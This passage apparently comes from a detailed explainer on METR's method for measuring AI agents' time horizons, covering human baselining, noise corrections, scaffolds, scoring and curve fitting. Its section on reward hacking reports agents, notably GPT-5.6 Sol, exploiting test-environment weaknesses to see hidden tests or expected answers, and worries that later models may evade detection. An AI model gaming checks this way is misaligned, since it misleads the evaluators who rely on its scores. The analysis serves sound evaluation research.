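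*OSWORLD 2.0* also questions whether human time is the right scale for computer use. It groups tasks by how hard they were for agents, measured by the average share of points that five models earned. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11 percent were easy for the agents and 44 percent were hard. Of those that take people more than two hours, 76 percent were hard. Long tasks are thus usually hard for agents, but short tasks are often hard too. One reason is that the agents see the screen only as occasional screenshots. A person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent clicks where the window was in the last screenshot.

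The paper concludes that the trends found on software tasks transfer only partially to computer use. That is a fair reading, but the annotators' broad time ranges would weaken the measured relationship between human time and agent success even if exact times predicted success well. Timing human attempts and adding more tasks that take between two and 45 minutes would show how much of the difference from software tasks is real.

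### When a horizon is worth computing

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging any measure that expresses AI capability in an outside unit such as human time. Together with the cases above, they suggest what an evaluator should check before calculating a horizon from a set of tasks:

- People with similar skill and background knowledge have timed the tasks, or timed attempts on a sample have confirmed the estimates. A price or a broad guess is not enough.
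- Success falls clearly as tasks get longer, and it does so for most models. Sorting the tasks into four or five bands of length is a simple way to see this. If success is about the same in neighbouring bands, a longer horizon there says little about capability.
- The agent's success rate is above the chosen level in some bands and below it in others, with plenty of tasks near the crossing point. High levels need far more tasks: METR estimates that a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band.
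- Models broadly agree about which tasks are hard. If one agent passes the tasks that another fails, and the other way round, no single scale can rank them both.
- Short and long tasks involve similar work. Otherwise a change in the kind of task can look like an effect of length, a weakness of METR's own suite at around one minute.
- The tasks represent the work that the horizon is supposed to describe, and their makers did not pick them because current models fail them.
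- Equal multiples of human time correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty. A set that falls short here can still yield a horizon for each agent, but the evaluator shouldn't treat every doubling as the same amount of progress.

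## Choosing tasks and giving each a length in human time

Calculating a time horizon requires a list of tasks and a length for each one, measured in minutes or hours of human work. Errors in those lengths cause errors in the horizon. If every task in a suite took people twice as long as its rated length, every agent's correct horizon would be twice the reported one, because the fitted curve depends only on the ratio between horizon and task length. METR has timed people on most of its tasks, but it relies on estimates for most tasks that take a working day or more.

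### What counts as one task

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each would keep one person busy for 1,000 hours, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could take one problem each and finish within the hour. Looking for a few facts in a text of ten million words can also be split, since many readers could search different parts at once. METR's typical example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

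Task length therefore measures work that has to happen in sequence. METR (2026) calls this "serial human labor" in a January note on the limits of its method. The rule stops an evaluator from getting a long horizon out of easy work. Without it, an evaluator could combine 100 one-hour problems into one task, set the pass mark at 50 correct answers, and credit an agent that solves slightly more than half of them with completing a 100-hour task.

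The word "trivially" leaves room for judgement, especially for long tasks. Teams divide up most projects that take months, but the parts have to fit together, so the work is only partly separable. METR's tasks avoid this difficulty because they are all self-contained, which also makes them unlike much of the work that people do over months.

### The three parts of the suite

METR's first suite, TH1.0, draws on three collections of tasks. TH1.1 keeps all three but changes the proportions.

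| Part | Tasks in TH1.0 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library (several hours) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Write a fast program for a graphics processor that computes running totals over 100 billion inputs |

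HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each task has written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR aimed for realistic tasks rather than the hardest possible ones, and they expect people with a few years of relevant experience to solve most of them. At least one person completed each task, confirming that the instructions were sufficient.

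METR wrote SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) to make it possible to measure the horizons of early models such as GPT-3. Its tasks are single steps that programmers perform many times a day, including picking the right file, deciding which team should investigate an alert, completing one word of code and doing simple arithmetic. The task writers produced 71 questions before they ran any model on them, which made it harder to favour or handicap the models, even by accident. They then dropped five questions that more than one person had failed. Most SWAA tasks take between two and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so the suite has few tasks in between and measures horizons in that range less well.

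For the open-ended RE-Bench tasks, the rating of eight hours is the time limit METR set, not a time anyone needed to complete them.

For TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the first suite, and removed 15 tasks. It also revised 53 of the remaining tasks, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass by exploiting the scoring. METR changed the human time for 26 of the revised tasks, or about one in six of all the tasks it carried over. METR acknowledges that it has no rigid criteria for deciding which tasks belong in the suite, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

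METR keeps most of its tasks private so that AI developers don't train on them. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR reports that leaving out the public tasks usually changes a 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops from about 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. More likely, the model is unusually good at this type of problem, and a handful of eight-hour tasks strongly affect its estimated horizon because the suite has so few long tasks.

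### Timing people

METR's contractors attempt the HCAST tasks as quickly as they can, without AI tools, in the same computing environment as the agents. METR records the contractors' screens and audio to check for cheating.

This arrangement is too imprecise for SWAA because it adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each measurement. METR employees therefore answered its questions in a custom web app. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Each question has three or four baselines.

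Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human baselines, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA questions, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks in the first suite, so researchers estimated their length from similar tasks with successful baselines or from test runs under less strict conditions. The longest tasks rely most on such estimates. Six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.0 had human baselines, compared with only five of the 31 in TH1.1.

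Cost is the main obstacle to getting human baselines for long tasks. Suppose METR wanted three successful baselines for a 20-hour task, half of all attempts failed, and every attempt took the full 20 hours. At $100 an hour, the six attempts would take 120 hours and cost $12,000.

### Averaging the successful attempts

When several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times. It multiplies the times together and takes the square root for two people, the cube root for three, and so on. Suppose one person takes one hour and another takes four:

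- **Arithmetic mean:** (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 hours
- **Geometric mean:** √(1 × 4) = 2 hours

The geometric mean of two hours treats the two people symmetrically, since one took half that time and the other took twice that time. Very slow attempts also affect it less than they affect the arithmetic mean. If a third person took 16 hours, the arithmetic mean would rise to seven hours, but the geometric mean only to four.

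Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are spread roughly evenly around their centre on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts the models' success better. According to METR's January note, the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%, the same gap as in the two-person example, and would lengthen horizons by a roughly similar amount. The arithmetic mean would be better for a manager who wants to know how many hours a long list of tasks would take, because slow attempts use up real hours. The geometric mean is reasonable for a scale of difficulty, but it makes the published horizons somewhat shorter than many readers would assume.

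### Contractors and maintainers

A task's measured length depends far more on whose time METR uses than on how it averages the times. In the small experiment with problems from METR's own software project, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers on four problems. A maintainer repaired a chart-drawing step in five minutes, while a contractor needed 81. On another problem, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor took 113, but the contractor's work still needed changes before the project could accept it, so these times understate the difference.

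Four problems from one project are too few to convert contractor hours into maintainer hours in general. The gap should also be smaller on HCAST, which METR designed to need little background knowledge. But even there, someone who does such work every day would be faster, because baseliners in a sample of recordings spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another.

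Baseliners' skill can have the opposite effect, making the measured lengths shorter. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much better than the average software engineer, who would therefore need more time for the same tasks. Top engineers, such as those at the leading AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. A task's length in human time thus depends on the skill and prior knowledge of the people doing it.

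### Leaving out failed attempts

METR calculates task lengths from successful attempts only. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after five and eight, METR records three hours. This makes the task look shorter than it was for the group as a whole.

The alternative is survival analysis, a statistical method that doctors use when some patients leave a study before its end. It would treat the two failures as evidence that the task takes one of those people more than five hours and the other more than eight, which would raise the estimate well above three hours. METR decided against it because many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom or the chance to earn more on another task.

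A check in the paper supports part of this argument. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human baseliners, they found a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task. It seems more likely that these experienced professionals often stopped too early than that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken them in spring 2025. But some of them must have failed because the task was hard, and METR's rule discards those failures too. Kwa and colleagues expect the recorded lengths to be too short on long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time.

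*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account lengthens the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The analysis is new and pseudonymous, and its author acknowledges that AI wrote practically all the code, though the code and documentation are public. One would expect an increase, but its size depends on how many of the failures are informative about the task, which nobody can determine from the times alone.

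### How noisy the lengths are

Even successful baselines vary widely. In its March note, METR compares attempts by different people at the same task and concludes that 80% of single baselines are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For a two-hour task, that range is roughly 40 minutes to six hours. The "true" length here is the typical time for METR's kind of baseliner, so the comparison can't detect an error that all these baseliners share.

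Timing more attempts makes a task's measured length more accurate. By METR's figures, the geometric mean of three baselines should be accurate to within a factor of about 1.8 in 80% of cases, if their errors are independent. Researchers' estimates are less accurate than a single baseline, with 80% of them within a factor of four. METR was able to test this on tasks for which someone had written down an estimate before anyone was timed.

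Even with more than 200 tasks, random errors in the length ratings do not cancel out at the upper end of the suite. Some of the tasks with the highest ratings really are the longest, but others are rated that high because the baseliner was slow or the estimate was too generous. As a group, the tasks rated longest are therefore probably shorter than their ratings. A strong agent that passes them appears able to handle longer work than it can, which inflates its 50% horizon. The same errors tend to lower 80% horizons, because failing a hard task that was rated too short looks like failing an easy one.

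METR tried two ways of measuring how much overestimated task lengths affect the results. The simpler one was to cap every task length at eight hours, so that a task rated at 20 hours counted as eight. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent. Some remained above eight hours, which suggests that they don't result from wildly overestimated long tasks. But a cap corrects only ratings above eight hours, so a two-hour task rated at six hours would stay in the data unchanged.

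The other method is called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". Since nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, METR added more of it, observed what happened to the horizons, and projected the effect backwards:

1. It multiplied the HCAST and RE-Bench task lengths by random factors, with larger factors for estimated lengths than for timed ones. It left the SWAA lengths alone, because they have little influence on the horizons in question.
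2. It made 200 such data sets at each level of added noise and calculated the horizon on every one. At level 1, the added noise was as large as the noise METR believes the lengths already contain.
3. It fitted a curve to the results, on which every additional unit of noise multiplies the horizon by the same factor, r.
4. It extended the curve back to level −1, where the existing noise would be gone. The corrected horizon is the original one divided by r.

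METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to an r of about 1.57. Dividing the model's 12-hour horizon by 1.57 gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36 percent. The correction makes little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, because those horizons were further below the length of the suite's longest tasks.

The backward step is the weak part of SIMEX because there are no data on that side of the curve. The simulations also varied widely. Adding one unit of noise sometimes left Claude Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR's best guess is that the leading models' 50% horizons should be cut by about 30 percent to correct for noise, but it can't rule out anything from no cut to 60 percent. Reassuringly, four versions of the fitted curve gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6,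 closer together than before the correction.

Correcting for noise shortens the horizons of the leading models, while counting failed attempts lengthens them. It is hard to tell from these analyses alone whether a published horizon of 12 hours is too long or too short.

### A small pool of baseliners

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Witkin argues that the baselines are so weak that they undermine the whole measure. METR found its 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin calculates that the tasks in the first suite had about three successful baselines each, with fewer for the harder tasks. In his view, such a small sample from one social circle cannot show how long software engineers in general need.

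He is right about software engineers in general, but METR's definition refers to skilled professionals, and three people can give a rough idea of how long a task takes someone like them. With few baselines per task, individual lengths are noisy, but much of that noise averages out across tasks, except among the longest ones. If METR's contacts are unusually fast or slow, the error affects every task, and more baselines from the same network would not reduce it.

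Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so slower work earned them more. They received $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. The success bonus was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the bonus for being fastest was twice that. If people spend three hours on a task on average, a contractor on $80 an hour who finishes first, in two hours, earns $160 in wages and $360 in bonuses, or $520. One who succeeds in four hours without being the fastest earns $320 in wages and a $120 bonus, or $440. Speed therefore pays well for anyone who has a chance of being first. Each additional hour still earns the others $80, so the objection has some merit, although METR has the opposite concern, that its scheme made people give up too soon.

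### What the errors do to the trend

METR's general answer to its critics, in the January note, is that the growth of horizons matters more than the exact horizon of any one model, and that consistent errors barely affect growth. Kwa and colleagues show why growth matters more with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Horizons would have to double about eight times from there to reach one working month, which would take 4.8 years at the past rate of one doubling every 218 days. If o1's real horizon were half as long, it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years, but if horizons doubled half as fast, it would take another 4.8 years.

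Errors that grow with task length also have little effect on the trend when it is measured over the whole period since 2019. Horizons rose by a factor of roughly 10,000 in that period, or about 13 doublings. If METR's ratings were correct for the shortest tasks and three times too long for the longest, the real increase would be between 11 and 12 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become about eight.

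The same kind of error matters much more over a short period. The 50% horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 3.3 months. If ratings near 12 hours were twice too long relative to those near one hour, the real doubling time would be about 4.6 months. METR's January note credits this concern to Tom Cunningham of METR, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The problem remains with the newest tasks, since Newsroom America describes the longer ones added in November 2026 as "estimated" to take people far more time.

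SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, provides an example of how such an error can arise. Its annotators did not time anyone. They estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR checked six of the problems with its own baseliners:

| Annotators' estimate | Length METR had assumed | Baseliners' times |
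|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (four problems) | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours (two problems) | 2 hours | Between 2 and 3 hours each |

People took about eight times as long as assumed on the short problems, but about as long as assumed on the longer ones. Weaker models, which mostly solve short problems, therefore get horizons that are far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's suite but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1 had 39 minutes on METR's suite and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. This exaggerates the improvement between them, and the doubling time comes out at around 70 days instead of the 143 that METR's own suite gives for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues consider the time estimates a likely reason for the difference, though six problems are too few to prove that they caused all of it.

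This example also weakens a common defence of the trend, that horizons grow at similar rates on other benchmarks. A follow-up comment on Transformer, apparently by Witkin, objects that many of those horizons also rest on annotators' guesses, so their similar growth rates don't independently confirm the trend. The SWE-bench Verified estimates show that such guesses can be wrong by very different amounts for short and long tasks.

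It is uncertain whether the length ratings for METR's own long tasks are too high or too low. Noise probably makes the longest ratings too high, which would exaggerate recent growth, but dropping failed attempts makes them too low, which would hide some of that growth. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would make the ratings too low as well. This is the only problem examined in the re-analysis that could change the doubling time. Testing it requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

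## Running the agent and scoring its attempts

Once each task has a length in human time, the evaluator runs the agent on it and scores the attempts. The choice of scoring rule can decide the result. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained a 50% horizon of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours from the same attempts, depending on how it counted those in which the model cheated.

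### Access and scaffold

METR says on its page of current estimates that it first sets up access to the model and learns how the model behaves. If the model isn't public yet, staff have to control who can use it and debug unfamiliar behaviour in its interface. If the developer has released the model for anyone to run, METR needs a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the data, since most of the tasks are private.

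METR then tries the model on a small development set, separate from the test tasks, to choose a scaffold and fix failures caused by the set-up. This separation makes METR less likely to tune the scaffold to the test tasks, which would raise the scores without making the agent better at anything else. For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues also avoided prompts and tools written for a particular task.

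METR has mostly used two scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop of one action at a time, while Triframe makes the model compare several options before every action. In the version that Kwa and colleagues describe, each step works like this:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three commands based on the plan and three that ignore it, to add variety.
3. It gives each of the six commands two scores between −2 and 2.
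4. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average score.

METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that seemed to struggle with tools and feedback in the simpler scaffold.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, and Kwa and colleagues write that it can make a very large difference. They spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet but made at most minor changes for the other models, so they describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. Uneven effort can also distort comparisons, because a model that engineers spent weeks on may look stronger than one run with a scaffold built for something else.

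### Runs, restarts and limits

To measure an agent, METR runs it six times on each task, down from about eight in the 2025 paper. The agent starts afresh each time, with a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Using six runs instead of eight probably makes little difference, because extra runs mainly improve the estimates for tasks where the agent's results vary. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

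METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs. Six runs on each of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 would make 1,368, while six on each of the 162 tasks that take a minute or more would make 972. METR may therefore no longer run the tasks that take less than a minute on new models. That would be sensible, since models have passed nearly all of them since GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues already list no results on those tasks for o3 and o4-mini.

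The runs should take about a day, but METR has to restart some of them because the software that manages them breaks down or a task needs repair. A crash is not evidence about the agent's ability, so counting it as a failure would make the estimated horizon too short.

A token budget that is too small would also shorten the horizon. In a February note on scaffolds, METR (2026) checks for this by plotting an agent's results against tokens used, counting every run still unfinished at a given point as a failure. If the curve levels off well before the limit, more tokens would probably change little. A sudden rise just before the limit suggests that the agent was running out of tokens and rushed to submit.

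All the models that Kwa and colleagues studied did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below their token limits. That plateau applies only to a particular way of spending tokens. A scaffold could instead have the model make several complete attempts and submit the best, which substantially improves results on some of these tasks. This might still be affordable, because more than 80 percent of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as a human expert's time.

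### Turning a score into a pass or a fail

A program scores each attempt between 0 and 1. Many tasks allow only those two values, but others give partial credit, which METR must convert to a pass or fail before fitting the curve. Kwa and colleagues set the threshold for each task at a level that represents human performance. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score the baseliners were trying to reach, so the agent is held to the same standard as the people whose times set the task length.

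The open-ended RE-Bench tasks have no such target, so the threshold is the average score of the seven-to-nine-hour human runs. If the experts' scores were spread evenly around that average, about half of them would pass. An agent that performs like a typical expert would then succeed 50% of the time on an eight-hour task, which is what an eight-hour 50% horizon is supposed to mean.

Converting a score to success or failure discards how far the attempt was above or below the threshold. Suppose two agents each attempt a task six times, and the threshold is 0.6. One scores 0.55 every time, and the other scores 0.65 three times and zero three times. The first agent has the higher average score, 0.55 against 0.325, but its success rate is zero and the second agent's is 50 percent. The conversion is reasonable if the task is to repair a program that is useless until it works, but less reasonable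 if the task is to make a program faster, since a slightly smaller improvement would still be valuable.

To test the effect of the thresholds, Kwa and colleagues recalculated the horizons with the continuous scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose from just under one hour to nearly two. Continuous scores make better use of the RE-Bench results, where the model passed only 4 percent of attempts and the pass rate is a poor measure of how close it came to passing. But Kwa and colleagues kept the thresholds, because earning half the points on a task is usually easier than passing it half the time. Continuous scoring probably also exaggerates the growth of horizons, because long tasks give partial credit more often than short ones.

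A scoring program can also be wrong. During the February scaffold tests, METR found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

Human graders could catch such mistakes and judge qualities that a program misses. When METR tested models on problems from its own software project, the project's maintainers graded the solutions as if a colleague had submitted them. A solution earned 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes, 0.75 if they could accept it despite small flaws and 1 if it was ready to use. Kwa and colleagues report correlations of 88 to 91 percent between different maintainers' grades, but only 50 to 60 percent between contractors', so good grading needs people who know the project. The maintainers took 3.5 minutes per attempt on average, or about 58 hours for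 every 1,000 attempts, and solutions to day-long tasks would presumably take longer to check. Automatic scoring saves this time, but METR later found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole.

### How much the scaffold matters

In February 2026, METR tested whether its scaffolds hold models back, since they are plainer than the coding scaffolds that companies have put a lot of work into, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, having already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

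METR then compared the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5's performance had not clearly levelled off in Claude Code, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, but the horizon barely changed.

The commercial scaffolds had no advantage, possibly because their makers designed them mainly for a user who checks in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

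This is good evidence that METR's scaffolds are not far behind for these two models, but weaker evidence that scaffolds hardly matter. METR tested GPT-5 but not GPT-5-Codex, a related model that may be much better at using Codex. METR doubts that this advantage would more than double the horizon, but even a somewhat smaller gain would equal months of progress at recent rates. Also, in preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so using a single scaffold for both could have put one of them at a disadvantage.

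More evidence comes from METR's change of software platform, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR measured several models on both platforms, with slightly different scaffolds and prompts but the same tasks:

| Model | TH1.0 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.0 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
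| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | – | – |

On the older tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect, and METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer in Inspect, but METR found no significant difference when it compared the scores task by task. On the newer tasks, the two platforms gave almost the same horizons. Such changes have moved a horizon by up to about a third. That is far less than the growth from one generation of models to the next, but enough to change the order of two similar models.

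A published horizon therefore holds only for a particular scaffold and token budget. In the February comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 ran with the ReAct scaffold and a budget of 8 million tokens. An evaluator who changed the scaffold or the budget could get a different horizon without either result being wrong.

### Looking for reward hacks

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR also calls this "cheating" and includes both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids. The second kind depends on how clearly the instructions state the rules. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

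After the runs, METR uses language models and keywords to search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and staff flag some runs by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. By default, a confirmed reward hack counts as a failure. Automatic checks miss some reward hacks. For example, one RE-Bench task forbids certain programming functions, but Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways a program could not detect. This had no meaningful effect on their results, but reward hacks matter much more when a model uses them often, especially on the few long tasks that determine a high horizon.

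### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in ReAct. In some attempts the model exploited weaknesses in the test environment to get information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways. To see how they differ, suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task six times. It passes twice and fails once without cheating, and it cheats in the other three attempts.

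| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 5 of 6 (83%) | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In the example, the agent's success rate is below 50 percent only if cheating counts as failure. Under either of the other rules, its success rate at 16 hours is above 50 percent, so the fitted curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. If this happens on most of the long tasks, that length can exceed the longest task in the suite, which is about 30 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizons of 71 and 270 hours are both extrapolations beyond that limit.

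Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to describe work that someone could use, since a client would not accept a faked result. But it also treats the agent as unable to do the task honestly, and if the agent could have done so, 11.3 hours is too short as a measure of its capability.

Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the agent would have succeeded in them as often as it did in its honest attempts at similar tasks. This is doubtful because an agent may cheat mainly when it is stuck, and the remaining attempts would then make it look more capable than it is. Discarding also removes a task if the agent cheated in every attempt at it. This left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

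Counting cheating as success assumes that finding a loophole is equivalent to doing the work, which is the weakest of the three assumptions. Finding a loophole can take skill, but one in a 20-hour task may be no harder to find than one in a one-hour task. If so, human time no longer indicates how difficult the task was for the agent, and the horizon loses its meaning.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure follows the same rule as METR's other horizons, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. But that ranking penalises GPT-5.6 Sol for every task it cheated on but could have solved honestly. METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead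 of the best existing ones on software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be better than choosing among the three rules, though it takes time and may reveal new loopholes. Even then, the result would depend on finding the reward hacks, because an undetected hack counts as a pass under all three rules. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would be more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore not enough to show that a model's passes are genuine.

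## Fitting the curve and reading off the horizon

After scoring, the evaluator knows how long each task takes people and how often the agent passed it, and then fits a curve to these data. METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope, and a computer searches for the pair that best matches the agent's results. That pair also determines the horizon at any other success rate, such as 80%.

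### The formula

Kwa and colleagues predict an agent's chance of passing a task with this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- **p** is the predicted probability that the agent passes the task.
- **t** is the task length.
- **h** is the agent's 50% horizon, in the same unit as t.
- **β** (beta) is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
- **log** is the natural logarithm.
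- **σ** (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The value h is the 50% horizon because the two logarithms are equal when a task is exactly as long as h. Their difference is then zero, and σ(0) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 for every value of β. The prediction is above 50% on shorter tasks, where the difference is positive, and below 50% on longer ones.

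The effect of the slope is easier to see if the formula is written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success shrink by a factor of 2^β, where β is the slope. With a slope of 1, they halve. With a slope of 0.5, they shrink by a factor of only about 1.4, so the agent fails more of the short tasks and passes more of the long ones than an agent with the same horizon and a slope of 1. With a slope of zero, task length would make no difference.

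The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm. Base-2 logarithms give the same horizon as natural logarithms but a slope 0.69 times as large, so slopes from different analyses are comparable only if the analyses use the same base.

The formula also doesn't account for lucky guesses, because its predicted success rate falls towards zero on tasks far beyond the horizon. Some of the shortest tasks in METR's suite are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Kwa and colleagues report that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and not meaningfully.

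### How the computer chooses h and β

For any pair of values for h and β, the formula predicts a success probability for every task. From these one can calculate how probable the agent's actual results would have been, which is the likelihood of the pair. The computer looks for the pair with the highest likelihood. It works with the logarithm of the likelihood, because this turns a long product into a sum over the tasks:

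log-likelihood = Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

S is the agent's observed success rate on a task, p is the predicted one, and w is the weight of the task.

Suppose an agent passed a task in six of eight attempts, so S is 0.75, and the task has a weight of 1. If the curve predicts 75%, the task contributes −0.56 to the sum, which is the best possible value. A prediction of 50% gives −0.69, and a prediction of 99% gives −1.16. The 99% prediction scores worst because it gives failure a probability of only 1%, yet the agent failed twice. This rule penalizes confident errors heavily, so a few failures on easy tasks can noticeably change the curve.

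The sum uses the success rate instead of the number of passes, so extra attempts make S more accurate but don't give the task more influence. For tasks of equal length and weight, only the average success rate matters. An agent that always passes half of the two-hour tasks and always fails the other half gets the same curve, and so the same horizon, as one that passes every two-hour task half the time. But someone who could try each task several times would complete many more of them with the second agent.

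METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results, so adding an agent doesn't change the others' horizons. In item response theory, by contrast, all the agents' results usually help determine each task's difficulty.

### Weighting the task families

Many of METR's tasks are similar to one another. In one family, the agent has to make crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make a puzzle three squares wide has a good chance of making a slightly larger one. An evaluator therefore learns less from 16 crossword tasks than from 16 unrelated tasks. METR's March 2026 note describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 tasks.

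To keep the large families from dominating, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Suppose a suite has two families whose tasks all take one hour. One has a single debugging task, which the agent always passes. The other has 16 crossword tasks, which it passes 25% of the time. The weights determine what success rate the suite shows for one-hour tasks:

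| Weight per task | Total weight, debugging | Total weight, crosswords | Weighted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1 | 16 | 29% |
| 1/√n | 1 | 4 | 40% |
| 1/n (every family equal) | 1 | 1 | 63% |

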